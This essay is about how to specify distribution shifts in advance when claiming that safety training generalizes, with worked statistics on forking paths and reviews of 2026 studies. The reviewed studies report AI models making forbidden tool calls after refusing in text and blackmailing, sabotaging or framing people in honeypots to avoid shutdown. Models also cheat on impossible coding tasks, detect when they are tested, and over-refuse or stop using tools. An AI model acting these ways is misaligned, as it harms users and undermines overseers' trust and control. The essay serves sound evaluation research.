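# Specifying distribution shift in advance for claims that safety training generalizes

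## What it means to claim that safety training generalizes

Safety training is any training meant to make an AI model avoid harmful, deceptive or unauthorized behavior. Developers can train on only a small sample of the situations a model will later meet, so reports about safety training often include the claim that the improvement also holds in situations unlike the training data. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports that its gains "generalize beyond the domains used for training". Specifying distribution shift in advance means deciding, before running the tests, which new situations count, what to measure in them and what result would support the claim.

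### From chat refusals to tools

Suppose a language model has learned to refuse harmful requests in chat, and its developer then connects it to tools (functions the model can call to fetch a web page, send a message or make a payment). The developer claims that the model will also behave safely as an agent, a system that acts through such tools, even though no training example involved a tool.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fine-tuned each of seven open-weight models on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with ordinary answers. They then gave each model a tool for fetching web pages and 296 other harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page, and counted how often the model called the tool. Fine-tuning lowered the rate from 70.3% to 50.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 84.5% to 29.7% in Hermes-3 and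 from 89.9% to 28.4% in Mistral-Nemo-12B. All three still fetched the page for 95–99% of harmless requests to summarize it.

The other four models did worse. Llama-3.2-3B's rate of harmful calls fell from 64.2% to 28.0%, but the share of harmless requests it answered with a call also fell, from 100% to 80.7%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool at all. Qwen2.5-7B began to produce repeated tool-call tokens, and its call rate on harmful requests rose from 69.6% to 99.0%. Nawal and colleagues set these last three aside as failures of the training recipe. They treat the study as a pilot because each model had a single training run.

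Whether refusal training in chat carried over to tools depends on which models one counts. It did in three of the seven models, in three of the four that kept nearly all of their harmless tool use, and in three of three if one leaves out the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, as a failed run. Harmful calls fell in six of the seven, including two models that stopped doing anything. Each of these summaries fits the numbers, and Nawal and colleagues give no figure for how much harmless tool use a model must keep to count. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, would count with a cut-off of 80% but not with one of 90%.

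### What a test would have to show

More chat tests would not show whether safety training generalizes to tool use, because a model can refuse a harmful request in text and still attempt it with tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models, and all six sometimes refused in text while attempting the forbidden tool call in the same interaction. There were still 219 such cases when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the model to check that each action was authorized. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe call when tools were available. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that also take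 images as input. With tool use, the average rate of failed refusals rose from 40.7% to 47.7% in open-weight models and from 22.1% to 26.3% in proprietary ones.

These comparisons are good evidence that chat behavior is a poor stand-in for agent behavior, but they don't measure the effect of safety training, because they compare one model across two settings. Suppose training cut a model's unsafe tool calls from 90% to 50% while its chat refusals became nearly perfect. The gap between chat and tool use would be large, even though the training had generalized considerably. Measuring that generalization requires testing both the safety-trained model and a comparator, such as the same model before the training, in the *new* setting. Nawal and colleagues make this comparison.

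A test also needs to check that the model still does its job, since a model can avoid harmful actions by not acting at all. Command R 7B had the smallest gap in the study by Gupta and colleagues, at 10%, but it called tools on only 11% of harmful requests and 40% of benign ones. Every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. Its small gap partly reflects how rarely it used tools.

### Training distribution and distribution shift

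The training distribution is the kinds of inputs and situations the safety training drew on. For Nawal and colleagues, it was plain written requests with no tools available, and the harmful requests came from HarmBench (a public collection of harmful requests). A distribution shift is a describable difference between the training distribution and the situations in which someone tests or uses the model. Because there is no agreed way to measure how different two bodies of text are, anyone who claims a shift has to describe it in words, for example that a retrieval tool is available and the request contains a web address.

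A distribution shift is held out if no data from it was used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. If a team never trains on tool use, but trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one that behaves best with tools, then tool use is not held out, because the team used it to choose the model.

The experiment on refusal training included both new examples of the same kind and a new kind of situation. The 296 test requests were new to the models but came from the same collection as the 80 training requests. Testing the models on these requests in plain chat would have shown whether they had learned to refuse more than the 80 requests used in training. The tool made the situation new, and only that change is relevant to the claim about agents.

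Nawal and colleagues tested only one tool, which can only read pages, and leave messaging, payment and code-execution tools to future work. Describing a shift as "with tools" also leaves the wording of prompts and requests unspecified. When Cartagena and Teixeira varied only the safety wording of the system prompt, the share of runs without a forbidden call changed by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive. In Gupta and colleagues' matched requests, the tool versions also named specific tools, so their shift combines the presence of tools with a change of phrasing.

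### Why the usual split is not enough

Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts to avoid mistaking memorization for learning. They train models on the training set, compare them on the validation set, often many times, and keep the best. They then score the chosen model on the test set. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the test set should be used only once. If researchers adjust the model after seeing its test score and then test it again, the second score is no longer an unbiased estimate.

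The three parts usually come from randomly splitting one dataset, so all three are samples from the same population, *P*. The test score estimates the model's average performance over *P*, which Hofman and colleagues call "out-of-sample but in-distribution performance". A larger test set makes this estimate more precise. But if the agent situations form a different population, *Q*, the score does not guarantee anything about performance on *Q*, however large the test set is.

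Suppose a developer has 10,000 examples of chat refusals, sets 1,000 aside, trains on the rest, and finds that the model refuses 99% of the held-out requests. That figure is precise and useful for chat requests of the same kind, which come from *P*. Predicting whether the model will make a forbidden payment, which falls under *Q*, requires data from *Q* or an argument that *P* and *Q* are alike in the respects that matter.

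### The claim as a template

A claim that safety training generalizes becomes testable once it fits a sentence with blanks:

> Training **T**, on distribution **D**, lowers behavior **B** relative to comparator **C**, on shifts **S**, by metric **M**, by at least threshold **δ**.

Write r(X, S) for the rate of behavior B, as metric M measures it, when model X faces the situations in S. With X = T for the model that had the training and X = C for the comparator, the claim is then

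r(C, S) − r(T, S) ≥ δ.

The threshold δ is the value, set before testing, that the result must reach for the claim to count as supported. For the refusal training experiment, the blanks are filled in as follows.

| Blank | Filling from Nawal and colleagues |
|---|---|
| T, the training | Fine-tuning with one fixed recipe |
| D, the training distribution | 80 harmful chat requests with refusals, 80 harmless ones with answers, no tools |
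| B, the behavior | Calling the retrieval tool on a harmful request |
| C, the comparator | The same model before fine-tuning |
| S, the shifts | 296 other harmful requests, each with a web address and a retrieval tool |
| M, the metric | Share of requests that lead to a well-formed tool call |
| δ, the threshold | None stated |

The missing threshold matters most for Llama-3.1-8B. Its harmful calls fell by 19.6 points, but it still made the call on half of the harmful requests. That result would count as success for someone asking whether refusal training has any effect on tool use, but probably not for someone deciding whether to deploy the model. The template also needs a condition on harmless tool use, as the results for Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B show.

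S is the blank that a loosely worded claim hides best. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe work at Anthropic on agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions by a model acting as an agent, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their tests were honeypots: fictional scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. One remedy was to generate thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and train the model on good responses to them. Consider this sentence about it: *training on ethical dilemmas lowers misaligned behavior in scenarios that were absent from the training data.*

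Whether it is true that safety training generalizes to a set of situations S depends on what S is. If S is the honeypot tests themselves, the claim is true, since the best version of the training data reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate from 22% to about 3%. But the claim is also weak, because the training scenarios imitated the test scenarios. If S is the situations in Anthropic's automated alignment audit, which covers a wider range of failures, the claim is much stronger, but it fails. Kutasov and colleagues report that this kind of training did not reduce misalignment on the held-out audit metrics.

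A second training set in the same study consisted of chats in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. With about 3 million tokens, roughly a tenth or less of what the imitation scenarios used, it did as well on the honeypots and better on an older version of the audit. A honeypot in which the model must act for itself is a new kind of situation for a model trained only to give advice. The honeypots were therefore a weak test of generalization for the first training set and a much stronger one for the second. The template needs D as well as S because an evaluation's distance from training depends on the training set.

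The strength of that second result is limited because Kutasov and colleagues compared many variants of their data on the honeypots as they went along. That makes the honeypots a development test, one whose results may be used to improve the training, like the validation set in an ordinary train/validation/test split.

### Confirmatory tests and preregistration

Researchers should fill in every blank before they see the results. A confirmatory test follows a plan fixed beforehand, and its result decides the claim. An exploratory result comes from an analysis that the researchers chose after seeing some results. The summary "three of three models" from the opening case is exploratory. Nawal and colleagues describe no exclusion rule fixed beforehand, and they excluded models based on behavior in the test itself, so their word "pilot" is accurate.

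Exploratory research is as legitimate as confirmatory research. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), a proposal for the study of language-processing systems, treats exploratory work as the source of hypotheses and doesn't require a plan for it in advance. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that an exploratory finding presented as confirmatory is more likely to be a false positive than readers will assume, even if no one meant to mislead them. Forking paths, the many reasonable choices that researchers could have made differently had the data looked different, raise this risk.

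Preregistration is the usual way to show which analyses were planned in advance. It means recording a study's plan, with a date others can check, before the results exist. Readers can then compare the plan with the published paper. Researchers can still change course or try something new, as long as readers can see the change.

Preregistration came from medicine, where drug developers had reason to bury unfavorable results. According to *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, most jurisdictions now require researchers to register the methods and analysis plans of clinical trials in advance. Psychology adopted preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate. In machine learning, *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) cites several workshops at major conferences that accepted only preregistered work, though the 2021 proposal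 for language processing found the term almost absent from that field's main archive of papers. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises the worry that a badge for preregistered studies would push students away from exploratory work. Hofman and colleagues proposed a two-phase form of preregistration for predictive models in 2023, and Carro and colleagues have since written a protocol for AI evaluations in general.

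## How choosing tests after seeing results inflates a claim

A team that runs only one analysis, in good faith, can still report a biased result if different data would have led it to choose a different analysis. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) makes this argument about psychology experiments, and the argument applies almost unchanged to tests of safety training.

### One analysis, run once

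A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so a study of a nonexistent effect should give a false positive 5% of the time. That 5% is an average over all the datasets the study could have produced, so whether it holds depends on how the researchers would have analyzed the datasets they didn't get.

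Gelman and Loken compare four procedures. They write *y* for the data, *T* for the test statistic and φ for all the choices that go into a test, such as which cases to exclude and which comparison to make.

| Procedure | Notation | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Single test | T(y) | Run the only test there is |
| Pre-chosen test | T(y; φ) | Fix the choices beforehand, then run one test |
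| Data-dependent test | T(y; φ(y)) | Look at the data, make the choices that seem right, run one test |
| Fishing | T(y; φ_best(y)) | Run many tests and report the best |

The single test and the pre-chosen test keep the 5% false-positive rate. Gelman and Loken think the studies they criticize used data-dependent tests, and that researchers take this criticism as an accusation of fishing. The researchers reply, truthfully, that they ran only one test, but this doesn't show that they would have run the same test on other data.

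Suppose a team checks whether refusal training reduces forbidden calls with a payment tool and with a messaging tool, and the training affects neither. The team looks at the raw rates, sees that payments improved more, and runs one significance test on payments, because a forbidden payment does the most harm. If messaging had improved more, the team would have tested messaging, because users send messages far more often than they make payments. Both reasons are sensible, but the team still gets a false positive whenever the better of the two results passes the 5% significance threshold. If the results are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance would be the same if the team had run both tests and reported the better one.

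A test on payments has a 5% error rate if the team would have run it in any case. But the claim here is that the training carries over to tools, and either result would have supported it, so the relevant error rate is the chance that at least one of them is misleading.

Gelman and Loken's real cases include two studies from the same journal and year. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility, which they defined as days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle, were more likely to wear red or pink than women at other times in the cycle. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting intentions, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy reported an effect across all women, while Durante and colleagues reported opposite effects in single and committed women. Gelman and Loken accept that Beall and Tracy weren't fishing for a significant result, but argue that if the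 days outside both of Durante's windows had weakened the pattern, Beall and Tracy could have dropped them and cited the literature to justify it.

A researcher could insist that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data. Gelman and Loken find this implausible, and ask why someone who had settled the whole protocol beforehand would not preregister it. They are more sympathetic to the reply that a paper should report what the researchers found, even if different data would have led to a different paper. But a researcher who takes this view can't use the p-value as evidence, because 5% is no longer the false positive rate.

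They say preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their own projects, which often use public data they already know well, and they don't conclude that everyone should preregister everything. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, adds that a single preregistered comparison is not his preferred solution. In the 2013 paper, they recommend analyzing all the relevant comparisons together and, where new data are easy to collect, following an exploratory experiment with a preregistered one. Nosek, Spies and Motyl ran such a follow-up after finding a large, significant result. Their first estimate implied a better than 99% chance of finding the effect again, but the second experiment gave p = 0.59.

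### How this differs from hiding results or rewriting the hypothesis

If the developer in the example had tested payments and messaging and published only the success, that would have been deliberate selective reporting. If it had found an improvement only in payments and then written that it had expected the training to work for payments in particular, that would have been HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". *Big little lies*, a compendium of p-hacking methods, distinguishes HARKing, in which the researcher changes the hypothesis to fit the data, from p-hacking, in which the researcher keeps the hypothesis and changes the analysis until it gives the desired result. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* points out that HARKing need not be dishonest, because hindsight can convince people that they expected a result all along.

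A complete log of every run would reveal selective reporting but not a forking path, because the other analyses never took place. Publishing the code doesn't help much either. Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that open code lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't show which alternatives came before it. To tell whether the team would have analyzed different data the same way, readers need a record of what it planned before seeing the results.

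### Forks in a test of safety training

Vaccaro lists the choices researchers can make when they experiment on language models, from the model version and prompt wording to how they treat refusals. Testing whether safety training generalizes involves further choices, because the claim is often vague about which shifts it covers. Each row of the table below gives a decision that depends on the result.

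| Choice | After a good result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The tool is part of "agentic use" | The tool is out of scope |
| Distance | The shift is far from training, so success is impressive | The shift is too far for success to be a fair demand |
| Validity | Nobody looks for faults in the evaluation | Someone finds a fault, and the team drops the evaluation |
| Averaging | The first average stands | The team tries another weighting |
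| Checkpoint | The current version becomes the final one | The team reports an earlier or later version |

A team that doesn't specify in advance which shifts its claim covers, or how far they are from the training data, can defend the claim against any result. It can call a shift "far" when the model passes, even if the test closely resembled the training data, and "too far" when the model fails. For example, calling Anthropic's honeypot tests "out of distribution" would hide how much closer they were to one of the study's training sets than to the other.

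Dropping an evaluation as broken is harder to judge, because evaluations do break. A tool may time out, or a parser may count a refusal as a forbidden call. Rubin (2017) describes a similar problem in psychology under the heading *the garden of forking paths*: a researcher drops a question from a scale if including it makes the scale less reliable in the current sample. With a different sample from the same population, the researcher might have kept the question. In a safety evaluation, the bias comes from looking for faults mainly where the model did badly. Faults can also make a model look safer than it is. If the payment tool often crashes before a call goes through, forbidden payments will be rare, and a team pleased with the result has little reason to check the logs.

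The choice of average can reverse a result. Suppose a suite has 900 requests for a retrieval tool, on which training cut unsafe calls by 10 points, and 100 requests for a payment tool, on which unsafe calls rose by 20 points. Unsafe calls then fell by 7 points when averaged over requests but rose by 5 points when averaged over tools.

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, studied how the averaging rule affects how easily a developer can raise a model's rank by training on benchmark data. Using scores for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 24 tasks, they asked how many tasks a developer would have to train a given model on directly to rank it first. The median was 13 tasks under the ordinary mean and 22 under mean win rate, which counts how often a model beats each of the others and ignores the margin. Training on benchmark data is a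 different problem from switching averages after seeing results, but these figures show that, under the ordinary mean, large gains on about half the tasks can outweigh the rest.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in training. If the rate of unsafe calls varies randomly from one checkpoint to the next, the one with the lowest rate will look safer than it is. Researchers seldom pick the comparator's best checkpoint in the same way. Hofman and colleagues warn of a similar imbalance in predictive modeling, where researchers may tune their own method more than the baselines. Repeated tuning against the same shift makes this bias worse.

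### Twenty shifts and no effect

Suppose the training has no effect, and a developer tests it on 20 independent shifts, each with a 5% chance of a false success. The chance of at least one success to report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, compared with 5% if the developer had chosen a single shift in advance.

The best result will also look fairly large. The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value due to chance. If the estimates follow a normal distribution around zero, the highest of 20 will be 1.87 standard errors above zero on average. If each model gets 200 separate requests and about 10% of them lead to an unsafe call, the standard error is roughly 3 points. The developer's best shift will then show an average reduction of 5.6 points due to chance alone.

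| Shifts tested | Chance of at least one false success | Average best result, independent shifts | Average best result, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 23% | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 40% | 4.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 64% | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |

The percentages and the third column assume independence, which is unrealistic, because all the shifts involve the same trained model and the same comparator. If one training run happens to produce an unusually cautious model, that model will tend to do better everywhere. Suppose every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.5. Each estimate, in units of its standard error, is then

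√0.5 · Z + √0.5 · Eᵢ,

where Z is luck that all 20 shifts share and Eᵢ is luck particular to shift i. Z moves all the estimates together and averages zero, so it adds nothing to the expected maximum. What remains is √0.5 × 1.87, or about 1.32 standard errors, which is 4.0 points. The chance of at least one false success also falls, to about 34% if success means a significant reduction in a one-sided test.

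But correlation makes it more likely that many shifts will show false successes together. Ten or more false successes out of 20 would occur in about one in a hundred million studies if the shifts were independent, but in about 1% of studies if their correlation were 0.5. A developer with one lucky training run could see improvement on half of the shifts and mistake it for broad generalization. Testing more shifts on the same run wouldn't reveal the error, but a second training run might.

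Requiring statistical significance doesn't make the size of a selected result trustworthy. If the standard error is 3 points, an estimate must reach about 4.9 points to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Shifts with no true effect that pass this test will therefore have estimated effects of at least 4.9 points, and 6.2 on average. Corrections for multiple tests can bring the error rate back down, but only if the developer discloses how many shifts it tried.

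All of these amounts are small next to the largest effects in the literature. Refusal training cut Hermes-3's harmful tool calls by almost 55 points, and searching through 20 noisy results would not turn up a difference that large by chance. Gelman and Loken likewise say that multiple possible comparisons would not be a huge problem if real differences were large, samples were large, measurement errors were small and variation was low. Safety training often fails the last condition, as when the recipe that helped Hermes-3 made Qwen2.5-7B worse.

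### A real effect with the failures removed

When the effect of training varies between shifts, choosing tests after seeing the results can mislead even if the average effect is real. Suppose a developer tests a model and its comparator with ten tools and gets the following reductions in unsafe calls, each with a standard error of 3 points. Suppose also that the estimates and the true reductions over these tools both average 5 points.

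| Tool | Reduction (points) | Reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Web retrieval | 12 | |
| Calendar | 11 | |
| Messaging | 10 | |
| File search | 9 | |
| Customer records | 8 | |
| Web forms | 7 | |
| Spreadsheets | 6 | |
| Code execution | −2 | The test environment was unreliable |
| Delegating to other agents | −4 | Too far from the training data |
| Payments | −7 | Out of scope |

Unsafe calls fell with seven tools and rose with three. If the developer drops those three, it can report that training helped with every tool, by 9 points on average. If the claim requires an average drop of at least 8 points, it fails when all ten tools are counted but passes when only the seven are.

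The remaining results also look much more consistent. The ten estimates have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, far more than chance would produce with a standard error of 3. The seven have a standard deviation of 2.2, so a reader would see no sign that the effect differs between tools. If the tools are treated as a sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the average reduction runs from 0.1 to 9.9 points with all ten and from 7.0 to 11.0 with seven. Someone who saw only the second interval would expect a solid improvement when connecting the model to an eleventh tool. The full data give much less reason to expect one, and the training may have made payments worse.

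I think this is the more serious danger for claims about safety training. Unlike with the previous one, collecting more data per tool does not help.

With a million requests per tool, the standard errors would be close to zero, but dropping the three failures would still raise the average from 5 points to 9.

The developer could instead openly narrow its claim to the seven tools where training worked. That would be honest, but the result would be exploratory, because the developer chose the claim's scope after seeing the results. To confirm the narrower claim, it would have to say what the seven tools have in common and then test other tools that share that property.

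### Changing the question or the scoring

A team can keep every shift in the study and still get very different results by changing the question it asks. Hofman and colleagues cite earlier work on predicting how widely social media posts spread. With the same data and model specification, predicting whether a post would get at least 10 re-posts gave accuracies close to 100%, while predicting the number of re-posts gave an R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for) of about 35%. Few posts reach 10 re-posts, so a model that always answers "no" will usually be right. A researcher who tried both questions might publish the first result as a success and discard the second. Using the test set only once wouldn't prevent this, because the researcher could choose the easier question during validation.

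When unsafe behavior is rare, a developer can also wait to see the results before choosing how to report them. If a model makes a forbidden payment in 2% of runs before safety training and 1% afterwards, the developer can report that the model is safe in 99% of runs, that training halved the rate of forbidden payments, or that it lowered the rate by one percentage point. All three are true, but they would give readers very different impressions.

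Vaccaro shows how widely results can vary when many choices change at once. The experiment tested anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers into 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all show human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro therefore considers a study that commits to three models and reports all three much stronger than one that tests six and reports the three that worked.

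Some of that spread reflects real differences between models and questions, and some is chance, since models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, removed this chance variation by keeping each system's predictions fixed and changing only the scoring. Their main test case was software that reads a document and lists the relations between the people, places and things it mentions. They measured how much better each system did on relations within one sentence than on relations that span several, and compared systems by this gap.

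In 57 checks on 21 pairs of systems, the order of the two systems reversed 13 times. Ten reversals came from choosing whether to apply one fixed confidence cut-off to every system or let each system use its own. The other three came from replacing the original reference answers with a corrected version. In the clearest of these three, one system's gap was larger than the other's by 0.031 under the original answers and smaller by 0.005 under the corrected ones. The first difference is clear, but the second is too small to distinguish from zero.

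The audit is weaker evidence than the word "registered" in its subtitle suggests. Lu and colleagues froze their plan on October 3, 2026, but some of the data already existed by then, and they logged 147 amendments. They label the count of reversals exploratory. The 13 reversals are not independent because they share systems, and those systems were retrained substitutes, used because the released versions scored below their published figures. The audit still shows that a ranking can change while every prediction stays the same, but the frequency of 13 in 57 may not hold elsewhere. In the audit's other tasks, correcting the reference answers reversed 88 of 990 pairs among 45 released systems, but all 88 pairs were too close to separate statistically. The ranking of three code-writing models did not change under a stricter set of tests.

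Lu and colleagues also prove that changing the scoring choice cannot reverse the order of two systems if the gap between their original scores is larger than the combined size of the changes in their scores. A safety-trained model that beats its comparator by 20 points would therefore stay ahead under any scoring choice that moves each model's rate by less than 10 points. A lead of 5.6 points, the average best result across 20 shifts when there is no effect, could disappear if each rate moved by 3 points.

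## Three laboratory studies from 2026 and the choices behind their conclusions

Between March and June 2026, OpenAI published two studies of whether safety training carries over to new situations, and Anthropic published one. Two report broad success, and the third found effects that mostly weakened in situations unlike the training data. The researchers all tested their models in several kinds of situation, so they could have reached a different main conclusion by emphasizing another test, comparator or average. None of the studies gives a threshold for success, and most of the choices are undated. The researchers may well have made them beforehand, but readers can't check.

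### Rewarding beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown), and had a language model generate difficult conversations for each trait in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They trained one model with 5% of its reinforcement learning on these conversations and 95% on a standard mix. The comparison model started from the same model and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on the standard mix.

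The average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607 on new conversations of the same kind, which covered seven of the traits. The claim about generalization is based on 53 other evaluations, which cover deception, harmful advice, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task) and other failures. The trained model did better on 44 of them, with a mean improvement of 9.1 percentage points. Jagadeesh and colleagues then applied a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. After the correction, 30 improvements and 3 regressions were significant.

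Thirty significant improvements are far too many to attribute to noise in the individual tests. But the error bars cover only variation between test samples, so they would not reveal a lucky training run, and the number of runs per arm is not stated. One result suggests that runs might differ a good deal. The trained model scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, against 23.4% for the baseline, with a p-value below one in a billion. Rewarding honesty and care may help with programming, but two runs could also differ by seven points for reasons unrelated to the traits, and a p-value based on test samples does not distinguish between these explanations.

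As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. On ten representative evaluations, this model showed no significant improvement over the baseline, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The baseline was therefore probably not an unusually bad run, since a second run without the trait rewards scored close to it. Two further models with trait rewards also beat the baseline. The direction of the effect looks fairly secure, though its size is less certain.

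Jagadeesh and colleagues used those two further models to test how far the effect reaches. Gains on health evaluations might only reflect extra practice with health questions, so they left health and science conversations out of one model's trait data. They plot this model's results on four health and mental health evaluations and report gains similar to the main model's. In their introduction, they report improvements across ten such evaluations for this model. The results section gives counts for ten (nine improved, seven of them significantly), but these appear to be for the main model.

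The ten are the "retained" internal evaluations, those for which both models had results at training step 200. Requiring complete results is sensible and needn't favor either model. The team doesn't say how many evaluations this rule removed or when they adopted it.

The other model had only health conversations in its trait data. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, by 11.3 points on average. Fourteen of the improvements and one decline were significant. Its largest reported gain came on impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. The score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The gain on a general test of misalignment was 3.7 points and not significant.

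Jagadeesh and colleagues call this arm their clearest evidence of transfer, and it does involve the largest shift in the study. Medical conversations and rigged coding tasks have different subjects, formats and graders. The team does not state how it chose 19 evaluations for this arm when the main comparison used 53. In a blog post about the study, the team writes that the transfer from health data "was initially surprising to us and partly inspired this work". The hypothesis therefore came at least partly from an earlier observation, and the experiment confirms it only to the extent that the models and evaluations differ from those in that observation. The team does not state whether they differ.

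### What the average of 9.1 points contains

Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real user traffic. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite these when discussing evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. The trained model improved on 14 of the 16, but the mean improvement was only 3.6 points. If this mean and the overall mean each cover every evaluation in their sets, the mean gain on the other 37 was about 11.5 points. If the team had set a threshold of 5 points in advance, the claim would have passed on all 53 evaluations but failed with real traffic as the declared primary shift.

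Refusals also make the average harder to interpret, because a model can do well on many safety tests by refusing. On the alignment evaluations, the trained model refused 23.9% of the time and the baseline 13.2%. In everyday conversations the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that neither model refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

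Seven of the 20 evaluations listed in an appendix are trait evaluations that resemble the training data. The average gain is 0.199 on those seven and 0.061 on the other 13. Among the 13, the gain is close to zero on the tests of scheming (+0.002), deception in the model's written reasoning (−0.003) and multimodal deception (+0.011), and on these three tests better behavior is hard to separate from more frequent refusal. The restricted analysis could also understate the improvement, because it discards the prompts on which the trained model was cautious and the baseline was not, and some of those refusals may have been right. Overall, refusals don't explain away the improvement, but the relevant gain for new situations is closer to 0.06 than to the 0.11 average across all 20 evaluations.

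The paper also tests persistence, meaning whether good behavior survives attempts to undo it. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.07, and the comparison model's fell by 0.46. But the comparison model in this test had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning in general might explain the difference. The result of the test with harmful prompts is easier to interpret because the comparison was with the ordinary baseline. A prompt to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119.

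How far the 53 evaluations lie from the training data is debatable. A test for deceptive reasoning looks different from a training conversation about truthfulness, but a general tendency to be honest may affect performance on both. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on the trait evaluation correlated at 0.84 with scores on DeceptionBench, a public test of deception, though the average correlation with alignment evaluations was only 0.25. Jagadeesh and colleagues regard such overlap as part of their hypothesis that a few shared tendencies underlie many kinds of good behavior.

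This makes the term "out-of-distribution" hard to apply. If the hypothesis is right, many of the evaluations are close to the training data in the respect that matters most. The two arms with restricted domains don't remove this difficulty, because a model can learn honesty from health conversations and then apply it to code. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments "do not exhaustively resolve" what should count as true out-of-distribution generalization.

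### Training on near copies of the test, or on advice

Kutasov and colleagues began with a known failure. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three honeypots, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which it faced a similar temptation and resisted it, but this reduced the rate only to 15%.

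They then changed how they produced the responses, adding instructions about ethics to the system prompt during data generation and removing them before training. In the resulting responses, the model declined to misbehave and also reasoned about its values. With the best set of instructions, the misalignment rate fell to about 3%, and with about 85 million tokens it fell to about 1%.

The appendix lists eight sets of instructions, including separate ones on honesty, transparency and deference to humans. The best was a broad combination. It was chosen using the same honeypots that produced the 3% rate, so that rate looks somewhat better than it should. However, the same method gave an even lower rate when Kutasov and colleagues scaled it up with a larger dataset, which supports the finding.

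This kind of training did not improve results on the held-out automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

On the honeypots, their alternative, the 3-million-token dataset of advice on users' ethical dilemmas, matched even the 85-million-token version of the near-test data. This result depends heavily on how they wrote the advice. In the last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. The evidence therefore supports a claim about this recipe for producing the advice, but not a broader claim about "training on advice".

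The advice data also differ from the honeypots more in form than in theme. The users' dilemmas involve reaching a reasonable goal by violating norms or evading oversight, much like the temptations in the honeypots. According to the appendix, the researchers began by giving a model a summary of the behavior that worried them and asking it for relevant principles. That behavior was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The researchers therefore aimed the data at the failure but avoided the setting of the honeypots. The experiment is good evidence that training transfers from advice to action, but weaker evidence that it transfers to kinds of wrongdoing nobody had in mind.

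The advice model's better result on the older version of the automated assessment was in the overall "misaligned behavior" category. The team does not say why it used an older version or whether it had picked that category as the main one. The older version may have been current when the team ran the experiments.

Another experiment in the same study comes closest to testing whether chat training carries over to tools. The researchers took chat-based training environments with harmful requests, added tool definitions that the model never needed, and made the system prompts more varied. Performance on the honeypots improved faster than with the simple chat environments alone, a difference that Kutasov and colleagues describe as small but significant. Because they changed the tools and the system prompts together, the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

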